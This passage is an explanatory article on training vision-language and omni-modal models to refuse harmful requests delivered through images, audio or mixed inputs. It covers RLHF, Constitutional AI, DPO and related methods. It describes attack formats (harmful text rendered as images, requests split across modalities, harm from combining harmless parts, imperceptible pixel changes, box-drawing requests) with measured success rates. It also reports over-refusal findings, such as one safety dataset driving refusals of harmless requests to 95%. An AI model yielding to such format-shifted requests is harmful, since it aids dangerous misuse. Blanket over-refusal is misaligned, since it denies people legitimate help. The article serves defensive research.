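# Training AI models to refuse harmful requests made through images, audio and mixed formats

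## How models learn to refuse, and what images and audio change

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one modality, or kind of input, such as text, images, audio or video. A vision-language model takes text and images, and an omni-modal model also takes audio and often video. Most people use these models for ordinary things, like reading a chart or asking a question aloud, but some ask for help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers counter this with refusal training, which is any training after pretraining that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict its data.

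Refusal training was developed around typed requests. But a harmful request can also be a photograph of a handwritten note, a recording, or a picture and a caption that each look harmless alone. Developers have to decide whether to create such requests and train on them, which takes money and effort, or to trust that what a model learns from text will also apply to images and audio.

### Refusal training

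The simplest kind of training is supervised. Someone writes a harmful request and a good reply to it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more probable. This gives the model one acceptable reply per request to imitate, but no information about which of two flawed replies is worse.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that missing information. The model writes two answers to the same input and a human labeller marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. Developers use tens of thousands of these pairs to train a second model, called the reward model or preference model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the first model toward answers that score well. No person looks at most of these new answers, so any quirk in the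 labellers' choices passes through the reward model into the first model.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes one such quirk in earlier models from the AI company Anthropic. The trained assistant often refused questions that were merely controversial, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmless of two answers during training, which favored canned evasions because they harm nobody.

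Their alternative, Constitutional AI, replaces all human labels for harm with the judgements of a model that works from written principles. In the first of its two stages, a model critiques and revises its own answers. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an invented app. The developers instruct the model to identify what is harmful in that answer, and it responds that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 harmful requests, using one of 16 principles chosen at random in each round. People had written 42,496 of the requests, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary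 helpful answers.

The second stage is RLHF with a model, instead of people, judging harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a feedback model is given a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful according to a stated principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label, so a 70–30 judgement is recorded as 70–30 rather than as a full preference for one answer. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, 135,296 comparisons in all. The reward model and reinforcement learning steps were unchanged. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than the RLHF models, and it was almost never evasive. Too much of this training made it use stock phrases assuring users that they are valued.

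All the requests in that work were typed, but neither method requires typed requests. The input in a preference pair can include a picture or a recording, as long as the person or model comparing the two answers can see or hear it.

### From pixels and sound to a language model

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits typed text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector in a table learned in training. Images and audio have no entries in that table, so most multimodal models add two parts. An encoder, which is a separate network, turns pixels or sound into vectors, and a projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors to the length the language model accepts. The language model then processes the projector's vectors and the text vectors together in one sequence.

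*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to join an image encoder, a projector and a language model. Developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on captioned images, until the language model gives a high probability to the right caption. They then train all three parts together on instructions about images. In the first round, the projector learns to produce vectors from which the language model can generate the caption. Those vectors do not have to resemble the vectors of the caption's words, and in practice they do not.

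The same question produces a different number of vectors when it is typed, spoken or shown in an image. "What is the capital of France?" makes about seven tokens when typed, and so about seven vectors. If the question takes two seconds to say, the language model receives 12 or 13 vectors in the omni-modal model that Alibaba's Qwen Team describes in its *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which produces one audio vector every 160 milliseconds. The encoder in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces 25 a second, which makes 50. The vision-language model underneath *TLive-Omni* (2026), a system for live-stream shopping, makes one vector for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. If the question is written in a picture of 640 by 320 pixels, that model produces 200 vectors, most of them for blank background.

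The vectors also lie in a different region of the space. In LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, Yang and colleagues found that image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that growth alone will not close such gaps. A linear map, the simplest kind of projector, preserves sums, so if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" among the image vectors, the same equation must hold among the text vectors. But the equations that hold in vision models differ from those that hold in text models. Every text model they tested placed the right answer to analogies like "king is to queen as man is to woman" among its ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time, while no vision model reached 45%.

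They trace this to the data, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture contains. Two photographs of a small bird on a branch can have nearly identical captions (similarity 0.97, where 1 is the maximum) but unrelated image vectors (−0.06). The theorem covers only linear projectors, and many current projectors are not linear. However, Gideoni and colleagues also report a failure in trained models that should worry anyone who relies on carry-over. A vision-language model can fail to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts each represent, if the concept was missing from the paired data that joined them.

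Speech shows a related pattern. One explanation, according to a review of earlier work in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), is that speech produces longer sequences with meaning spread thinly over them. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained eight speech models and found that, from layer to layer, the vectors for a spoken and a typed request point in more similar directions but grow farther apart. On average, the models scored 25% lower on speech than their base models did on text. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed the same questions through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. In the early layers, the speech vectors didn't resemble the text vectors from any layer. The two matched well in the middle layers but still led to different answers in the last layers. On a set of reasoning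 problems, the model got 72.7% right from text and 59.9% from speech. Most of the difference came from puzzles about chains of liars and truth-tellers, and there was no gap on navigation problems.

These are quiz questions, and refusal may behave differently. Training on typed requests shapes how a model responds to vectors that come from typed words. If a request in an image ends up close to the same request in text somewhere inside the language model, and the later layers treat the two alike, it should trigger the same refusal. Otherwise, the model may not refuse. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the image-text gap and the rate of unsafe answers, but they tested only a handful of older open models. Their better evidence comes from training the projector to shrink the gap, with no safety data, which cut unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 by up to 16.3%.

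Adding an image sometimes strengthens refusal, though. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight models on harmful typed requests with and without a harmless image. Overall, the requests succeeded slightly less often with the image (31%) than without it (35%), but the models differed widely. The image cut the success rate from 30% to 9% for GPT-4o and raised it from 31% to 47% for Qwen VL Plus.

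Model architectures are also changing. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still calls designs with a vision encoder dominant, but it describes newer models, such as LongCat-Next, in which a single network is trained on text, images and audio converted into tokens from one shared vocabulary. Measurements on LLaVA-1.5 may not apply well to these models.

### Five types of attack format

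An attack format is the way an input carries a harmful request. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups threats by which part of the model's processing goes wrong: handling one modality, matching modalities to each other, or fusing them. Someone assembling training data needs to sort threats instead by what the attacker changes in the input, which gives five types.

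In the simplest case, the same request arrives as an image or audio instead of typed text. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test set for vision-language models, includes a harmless example in which a picture of the words "How to make a cake?" comes with a typed instruction to describe the image. The question could also be read aloud. The wording is unchanged, so a model that reads or hears it correctly has all the information it would have had from the typed version.

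An attacker can instead split the request across modalities. For example, the text asks for the steps to make the object in the picture, and the picture shows a paper boat or the words "paper boat". *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, some whole and some split, so the two kinds can be compared directly. The table shows, for three of the ten models tested, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, counting only requests the model understood.

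| Model | Whole request in one modality | Key phrase moved to picture, video or sound | Key phrase in both sound and picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 18.1% | 26.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15.9% | 45.4% | 58.8% |

Splitting made all three worse, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro only a little, so a model can handle split requests fairly well.

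In both of these types, the input contains a harmful phrase. In harm by combination, each part is harmless alone and the harm appears only when the parts are combined. An example is the question "Can I cross now?" with a picture of a red traffic light. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of such images. Within each pair, the question stays the same and the pictures differ only in one small region, such as the colour of the light or a detergent pod in place of food on a child's saucer. The researchers asked three vision-language models whether each combination was safe and, separately, what the picture showed, such as whether the light was red.

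The models described the edited detail correctly in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs but judged safety correctly in only 15 to 28. They had correctly reported the dangerous detail in 61 of the 78 hazards they passed as safe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied internal states from the safe run into the unsafe one and traced the failure to the connection between the image and the text that follows it. Strengthening that connection led the models to catch 32 of 59 hazards they had seen but judged safe. The questions come from an honest user about to have an accident, but a malicious request can have the same structure.

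A computer stores a picture as numbers, and an attacker can change them by amounts too small for a person to notice. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, a typical limit is that no single value changes by more than a small bound ε, so that max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε. In a harmless case, the model would describe a photograph of a cat as a toaster, though it still looks like a cat to everyone. A person checking such a picture for a training set would not see the alteration, and so could not label it.

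Finally, some requests have no text equivalent, so models can't carry over refusals learned from typed versions. For example, the question "Who is speaking?" has no meaning without the recording it refers to. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports training the model to refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence from the voice, and to hedge when asked about an accent ("they sound like they have a British accent"). Correct behaviour on these two kinds of request rose by 24 points over an early version. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding for Southeast Asian languages, later found that GPT-4o refused 89.5% of its speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly. It suggests that GPT-4o refused because of a policy against identifying speakers. This is a guess, but the perfect score on the answered questions makes it unlikely that the model was unable to recognise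 speakers.

### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A judge, often another model, decides which answers are harmful. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and its rate is the share of such harmless requests that the model refuses. The table shows invented results for five imaginary models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests written in pictures.

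| Imaginary model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests answered properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Refuses most pictures that contain writing | 5% | 80% | 20 |
| Refuses mostly by content | 8% | 6% | 94 |
| Cannot read writing in pictures | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The model that refuses most writing, which hardly anyone would want to use, scores better than the one that refuses by content if testers measure only attack success. If they measure only over-refusal, a model with no safeguards is among the best. Real models show the same trade-off. In the traffic-light experiment, InternVL3-8B labelled 39 of the 60 unsafe images safe and 8 of the safe images unsafe. Gemma-3-12B missed only 15 unsafe images but labelled 22 safe ones unsafe. A tester who counted only missed hazards would rate Gemma much safer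 without noticing that part of its lead comes from a general tendency to label images unsafe.

The last row of the table is a problem specific to images and audio. A model that can't make out the request gives a useless answer, which counts as harmless. Pan and colleagues therefore count only the cases where the model understood the input. Suppose a model understands 40 of 100 harmful recordings and gives a harmful answer to 20 of those 40. Its plain attack success rate is 20%, but its conditional rate is 50%. If the model got better at understanding audio, it would give more harmful answers even if it were no more willing to help.

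A model can have a low attack success rate without refusing often. On requests split between text and one other modality, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered harmfully 7.8% of the time and refused 49.4% of the time. The remaining answers, about two-fifths of the total, were neither harmful nor refusals. Many of these may be the kind of reply that Constitutional AI aimed for, which engages with the subject but withholds the harmful part.

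People who work on this take three positions. The first is to train on the attacks, by making harmful pictures, recordings and mixtures and adding them to the typed requests used in RLHF or Constitutional AI. The second is to rely on text training, on the view that a refusal learned from words will work wherever the language model ends up with the same meaning. The third is to concentrate on contrasting and harmless examples, such as the same question under a red and a green light, so that a model learns what makes a request harmful and not just what attacks look like. They disagree about whether refusal learned from text extends to vectors that came from a picture or a voice, and whether training on some attack formats protects against a held-out attack, one kept back for testing. They also disagree about how much over-refusal each kind of data causes, and whether anyone can make and label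 mixed requests reliably at a reasonable cost.

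## How image and audio examples are used in RLHF and Constitutional AI

Suppose someone photographs two bottles, one labelled bleach and the other ammonia, and types "Can I mix these to clean the bath?" The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, but mixing the two liquids produces a poisonous gas. A safe answer is "No, the fumes are poisonous. Use only one of them." An unsafe answer is "Yes, half of each works well."

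Supervised training uses only the safe answer to a request, while in RLHF people compare the safe answer with an unsafe one. In Constitutional AI a model makes that comparison, so it has to be able to interpret the image or audio in the request, for example by reading the labels on bottles in a photo.

### From a photograph to a preference update

The input is x = (q, v, a), where q is the typed question, v is the set of vectors that the encoder and projector make from the image, and a is the set of vectors from any recording. In the bottle example, a is empty. If the user asked the question aloud, q would be empty instead. All the training results in this section come from text and images, so for audio the formulas show only what a developer could do.

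A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller. The supervised loss measures how improbable the model π finds the safe answer, token by token:

L = −Σₜ log π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The w's are the tokens of the safe answer, and the formula does not include the unsafe answer. If the model gives the opening "No" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to 0.11.

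In RLHF, both answers count. Call the safe one y⁺ and the unsafe one y⁻. The reward model r gives each a score, and its comparison loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a labeller would prefer the safe answer. If a new reward model scores the safe answer 0.2 and the unsafe one 0.9, that probability is σ(−0.7) = 0.33 and the loss is 1.10. Training then raises the safe answer's score and lowers the unsafe one's. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 5.2 and 5.9 would give the same loss.

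The developer then trains the main model to earn a high reward without moving far from its starting version, π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β controls how strongly training penalizes that change. Without this term, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates. Developers often run this step with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

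Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model and trains on the preference pair itself:

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) reports that DPO can match or beat RLHF with PPO on tasks like summarisation, with a much simpler process. The table applies DPO to the bottle example, using invented probabilities and setting β to 0.1, as in *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

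| Point in training | Log-probability of safe answer | Log-probability of unsafe answer | Likelier answer | Loss | Push on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −15 | Unsafe, 148 times | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| After one update | −19 | −16 | Unsafe, 20 times | 0.598 | 0.045 |
| Much later | −17 | −19 | Safe, 7 times | 0.403 | 0.033 |

At the start π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to each answer's log-probability has size β × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. With a step size of 20, one update raises the safe answer's log-probability by 1 and lowers the unsafe answer's by 1. (Real updates change parameters that affect both answers, so the two changes are rarely equal in size.) The square bracket is now 1 − (−1) = 2, σ(0.2) is 0.55, and the next update is slightly smaller.

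The DPO loss can fall even while the safe answer becomes less likely. Log-probabilities of −21 and −20 would give a loss of 0.513, which is lower than after the first update, though the safe answer would be less likely than at the start.

A bigger gap in these formulas for multimodal training is that they include the image in x but don't require the model to use it. If "No" is the preferred answer to every question about mixing cleaning products, a model can lower its loss by learning to answer "No" to those questions, whatever products the image shows. Whether training on images teaches a model anything about images therefore depends on the data.

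### SPA-VL: the 2024 starting point

SPA-VL was an early large dataset for applying these losses to pictures. It has 100,788 examples, 93,258 of them for training, and each contains an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues searched a public image collection for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm, then used Google's Gemini models to write two questions and a statement about each picture. Twelve models supplied answers. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, compared two answers on harmlessness and helpfulness together and picked the better one, then judged the pair again in reverse order. The researchers kept a pair only when the two verdicts agreed.

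"Chosen" just means better than the alternative. A safety classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers unsafe, against 42.2% of the rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs with DPO and with PPO. The table gives attack success rates for their best models.

| Test | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (mostly requests with images) | 20.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
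| AdvBench (typed requests) | 98.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench with an added phrase that presses for compliance | 99.8% | 0% | 2.1% |
| HarmEval (SPA-VL's own test) | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |

PPO and DPO ended up with similar results, but DPO needed less data. With 5,000 pairs, typed requests still succeeded 36% of the time after PPO and 10% after DPO. With 1,000 pairs, both models still complied with more than 90% of typed requests.

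The contrast between the answers also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs drawn only from the three safest models, requests with the added phrase succeeded 65% of the time. The rate was 61% with pairs from only the five least safe models, and 6.5% with pairs from all twelve. This fits the idea that a model needs to see good and bad answers side by side.

These results are hard to interpret as evidence about images because LLaVA-1.5 complied with 98% of typed harmful requests before training. It had very little refusal behaviour, so much of what it learned from SPA-VL was probably how to refuse at all. One result suggests that what it learned was fairly general. The researchers had removed images with more than five words in them, yet the success rate of attacks using phrases written in pictures still fell from 22.6% to 0.6% with DPO.

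### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

GPT-4V's single verdict combines two judgments: whether a reply is helpful and whether it is safe. "Yes, half of each works well" answers directly and could seem helpful to a judge who ignores the danger, while a bare "I can't help with that" is safe but useless. If one label covers both qualities, the reward model has to infer how labellers weighed them against each other.

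*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BeaverTails-V, a dataset of about 32,000 questions about images, covering 20 kinds of harm. Each question comes with two answers, which have separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety. Unsafe answers are also graded as minor, moderate or severe. On the seven-point safety scale, a plain refusal scores near the middle, and only refusals that also warn or advise reach the top.

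Ji and colleagues also wanted images that affected how safely a model answered. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B the questions from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V with and without the pictures. Adding the pictures raised the rate of unsafe answers from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V. The difference between the datasets was much smaller with LLaVA-1.5, where pictures added 19 percentage points on SPA-VL and 22 on BeaverTails-V.

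They train a reward model R on the helpfulness labels, using the comparison loss above. A second model, the cost model C, trains on the safety labels and learns to give the unsafe answer the higher score. For the bottle example its loss is

L = −log σ(C(x, y⁻) − C(x, y⁺)) − k · [log σ(C(x, y⁻)) + log σ(−C(x, y⁺))]

The number k sets the weight of the part in square brackets, which pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. This fixes the meaning of zero. With the comparison term alone, only differences would count, and no one could set a limit on cost. With the zero point in place, the aim of training is

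maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0

No one can check that limit for every possible answer, so Ji and colleagues turn it into a penalty. The model minimises −J_R + λ · J_C, where J_R is the average reward and J_C the average cost. The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost, and it changes during training:

λ ← λ + α · (J_C − b), kept between 0 and a maximum

Here b is the cost limit and α is a step size. The penalty for harm rises when the cost of the answers is above the limit and falls when it is below.

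Suppose the unsafe answer about the bottles has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the safe answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Let α be 0.1 and b be 0. The safe answer scores higher only when λ is above one third. When λ is 0, the unsafe answer scores 3 and the safe answer scores 2. The unsafe answer's cost raises λ to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the safe answer scores 2.4 and the unsafe answer 2.2. The safe answer's cost is below the limit, so λ then falls to 0.3, where the unsafe answer scores 2.4 and the safe answer 2.3.

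Ji and colleagues saw similar swings in training. λ rose quickly to its maximum and stayed there while the model unlearned unsafe answers. It then fluctuated with the reward and cost, and finally fell to zero, presumably because the penalty was no longer needed to keep the model under the limit. They capped λ because unrestricted updates could make the model collapse, which they describe as more of a problem with images than with text alone. Holding λ fixed gave worse results, which depended heavily on the value chosen, and some models produced gibberish. When λ could change, helpfulness and safety both reached a win rate near 70%, whatever its starting value.

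A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change. It doesn't measure how many unsafe answers remain. Ji and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks, and win rates for both helpfulness and safety were above 50% every time, though once by only 3.4 points. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5 reached a 96% safety win rate with safety-only PPO but 58% with the combined method, which also trained for helpfulness. With DPO on helpfulness labels alone, the rate was 24%. The combined method thus gives up some safety to gain helpfulness.

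Harm also took more data to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of preferences correctly, while the cost model predicted only 54.5%, barely better than chance. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79.3%.

### Rules in place of a reward model

In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored answers with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. They collected pairs of images and instructions, some of them from SPA-VL, and used GPT-5 to rate the safety of the image, the text and the combination from 0 to 10. They tagged ratings of 3 or less as "unsafe" and ratings of 7 or more as "safe". They discarded pairs with intermediate or uncertain ratings, which left about 3,000 pairs for training. The bottles example should be tagged as a safe image and a safe text with an unsafe combination.

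During training, the model describes the image, writes its own three tags, and then refuses or answers. Its reward is

R = F × (0.5 · T + 0.5 · B)

F is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. T, for the tags, is 0 if the combination tag is wrong. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 each for a correct image tag and a correct text tag. B, for behaviour, is 1 only when the combination tag is right and the model refuses or answers as it should.

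Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. Rong and colleagues used groups of eight. The table shows a group of four for the bottles example.

| Tags for image, text, combination | Action | T | B | Reward | Relative to group |
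|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, unsafe | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.04 |
| Unsafe, safe, unsafe | Refuses | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.72 |
| Safe, safe, unsafe | Answers "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| Safe, safe, safe | Answers "Yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.53 |

A model that refuses after tagging the combination as safe also gets no reward, since it refused by luck. This scoring comes closer than a preference pair to teaching the model why the request is dangerous.

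However, Rong and colleagues detect refusals with a crude rule that searches for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe". The good answer from the start of this section, "No, the fumes are poisonous. Use only one of them", has none of these, so the rule could count it as compliance and withhold half the reward. A stock apology would receive the full reward. Bai and colleagues designed Constitutional AI partly to avoid such evasive replies.

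SafeGRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score on attacks from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100, and its score on a test of harm that comes from combining inputs from 86.5 to 94.3. Over-refusal barely changed, going from 21% to 20% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky. Supervised training on VLGuard, an older safety dataset, raised over-refusal to 95%. It also cut the average score on general tests from 78.0 to 16.9, partly because the model stopped answering in the expected format. SafeGRPO raised that average slightly, to 78.8.

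The comparison favours reinforcement learning, but the datasets and labels differ as well as the algorithm. Rong and colleagues call the method self-rewarded, but the correct tags come from GPT-5, so any mistakes it made directly affect the reward.

### Constitutional AI when the critic has to look

In the critique stage of Constitutional AI, a model reviews its own answer, which here is "Yes, half of each works well." A typed request gives the critic all the relevant words, but with the photograph, it has to read the labels to find out which liquids are in the bottles before it can apply any principle, such as one against dangerous advice.

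Suppose the critic mistakes the ammonia for distilled water. Diluting bleach with water is normal, so the critique identifies no problem, the revised answer is still "Yes", and fine-tuning makes that answer more likely. If the feedback model in the second stage misreads the label in the same way, it will treat "No, the fumes are poisonous" as a false alarm and might assign 80% probability to "Yes". The reward model is trained on that probability, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the unsafe answer.

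Bai and colleagues' four rounds of critique and revision may not help much here, because the same model processes the same vectors from its encoder every time. If the critic misread the label 10% of the time, all four rounds would fail in one case in 10,000 if its errors were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always repeated. Human labellers misread pictures too, but their mistakes don't come from the model's encoder, so they are less likely to coincide with the model's.

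In the traffic-light experiment, models often described the dangerous detail correctly but still judged the scene safe. A developer could have the critic describe the picture and state the consequences before giving a verdict, much as Rong and colleagues' prompt does. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that for text, written reasoning improved larger models' ability to pick the less harmful answer, and writing a critique first gave more harmless revisions than rewriting directly. Neither step would help a critic that has misread the label.

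A brief search found no published training run that applies Constitutional AI to harmful image or audio requests. The closest method found is in *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model answers a question about an image, and a separate judge model decides whether the answer is safe. If it isn't, the model explains what was wrong and tries again. The judge scores the new answer, and GRPO trains the model on the explanation and the correction together.

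This resembles critique and revision, but the judge flags the answer as unsafe before the model critiques it. The judge therefore does most of the detection, and the model only has to explain the problem. Yi and colleagues also penalise poor perception directly. The judge takes off 2 to 4 points out of 10 when an answer is vague about the image, and an answer that invents details can't score above 4.

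Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 for safety and 79.0 for helpfulness on six benchmarks, about 30 points higher than before training. Two of the benchmarks, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, come from datasets that also supplied training examples, so the averages partly measure performance on examples similar to the training data.

Anthropic now uses a different set of principles from the one Bai and colleagues tested. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses its January 2026 constitution directly in training, both to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) includes hard limits, such as a ban on help with bioweapons, but does not fully fit some of the company's specialised models. If developers apply principles like these to pictures or recordings, a model can misread the material at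 either training step. It can apply the bioweapons ban to a request made through a photograph only if it recognises what the photograph shows.

### Written principles without training

A developer can also apply a written principle while the model is answering, without any training. In *CoCA* (short for Constitutional Calibration), Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024) first added a principle to the prompt, such as "The assistant cannot provide answers related to illegal activities." This made LLaVA somewhat safer, so they looked for a way to amplify the effect.

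Before it picks each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. CoCA computes the logits twice, with the principle in the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

final logit = logit with principle + α · (logit with principle − logit without principle)

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No" without the principle, and 1.8 and 1.4 with it. If these were the only two candidates, adding the principle would raise the probability of "No" from 27% to 40%. Gao and colleagues set α to 4, which makes the final logits 1.0 for "Yes" and 3.0 for "No" and raises the probability of "No" to 88%. For a harmless request, the principle should hardly change the logits, so CoCA should hardly change the answer.

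When requests about illegal activity were written inside pictures, adding the principle to the prompt lowered the attack success rate for LLaVA-7B from 52.5% to 36.0%, and CoCA lowered it to 17.5%. It helped much less when the image combined writing with a generated picture, lowering the rate from 71.1% to 62.8%. The principle's wording also mattered, since a longer version that listed kinds of crime left the rate at 54.6%, slightly higher than with no principle.

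CoCA can only amplify an effect that the principle already has on the model's response. If the model misreads the ammonia label, the principle changes nothing, so CoCA has no difference to amplify. CoCA also doesn't change the model's parameters, so every answer requires the extra computation.

### Which parts of the model to update

A preference loss can change the encoder, the projector, the language model or any combination of them. Many developers freeze the vision parts and train only the language model. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* because models that refused a harmful question often complied when the user asked them to draw a box around the answer in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when they were phrased as questions, but only 9.7% when they were phrased as requests for boxes.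 After supervised training of the language model alone, it refused 96.5% of the box requests. On a kind of harm left out of training, the refusal rate for box requests rose from 4.9% to 68.9%.

The refusals in words show that the encoder was already supplying what the model needed in that case. But training the language model can't restore information that never reaches it. The encoder and projector might, for example, turn a photograph of bleach and ammonia and one of bleach and water into identical vectors. The question and the two candidate answers are the same for both photographs, but the answer preferred for one is the answer rejected for the other. If the square bracket in the DPO loss, times β, is m for one photograph, it is −m for the other. The average of −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m) is never less than 0.693, the loss at the start of training, so training the language model can't teach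 it to separate the two cases.

Training the projector as well lets the loss change the image vectors. This may matter for safety, since Yang and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers by training the projector without any safety data. Zhang and colleagues compared training the projector with freezing it, keeping the encoder frozen in both cases. With DPO, training the projector cut the attack success rate from 5.4% to 1.2% on images that combined pictures and writing, but made almost no difference on typed requests. They suggest that the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images. The effect is small, however. The percentages fit a test of 168 requests, which would mean harmful answers fell from nine to two. With PPO, harmful answers rose from three to five when the projector was trained too.

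Freezing the vision encoder and projector doesn't protect a model from bad training data. Rong and colleagues froze both when they trained on VLGuard, and their model refused 95% of harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues also froze both, but added ordinary box-drawing tasks and the original model's good answers to harmless requests to the training data. Their model's over-refusal still rose, but far less, from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench.

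The hardest decision is whether to train the encoder. Updating it is the only way to recover details that it discards, and it is also where tiny changes to pixels first take effect. But every image passes through the encoder, and most are ordinary ones such as charts and holiday photographs, so an update aimed at a few thousand harmful images can change how the model processes all the others. Zhang and colleagues and Shayegani and colleagues both left the encoder frozen, so their results can't show whether training it would be worth the risk.

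## The case for training on image and audio attacks

A model learns to refuse from examples, and most of those examples have been typed. Suppose that a share p of a developer's safety training consists of requests with images and the rest is typed. The total loss is

L = (1 − p) · L_text + p · L_image

If p is zero, training can bring L close to zero while L_image stays high. The model may still refuse harmful pictures, because pictures and words pass through the same language model, but training never corrects it when it fails to. Harmful pictures are then out of distribution, meaning that they differ from the inputs the model trained on. People who favour training on image attacks therefore want p to be above zero, and they argue the same for speech, video and mixtures.

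They also point to harms that have no text version, such as judging a speaker's intelligence from a voice or answering "What is this person's personality type?" about a photograph. This is hard to dispute, but it covers only some harmful requests. Many others could be typed, and for those the case for training on image and audio attacks depends on how well refusals learned from text carry over in practice.

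### GPT-4V

OpenAI added image requests to its safety training when it prepared GPT-4V. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model refused harmful text requests as reliably as its underlying language model. The company could therefore concentrate on new risks, especially harm from combining images with text.

OpenAI made many of the new examples from typed requests it already had. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each request, and OpenAI replaced each phrase with an image from the web. In "Can I mix bleach and ammonia to clean the bath?", for example, pictures could replace "bleach" and "ammonia", much like the photograph of two bottles. People then checked that the requests still meant the same and threw out the poor ones. OpenAI also varied the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, to make the refusals more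 robust.

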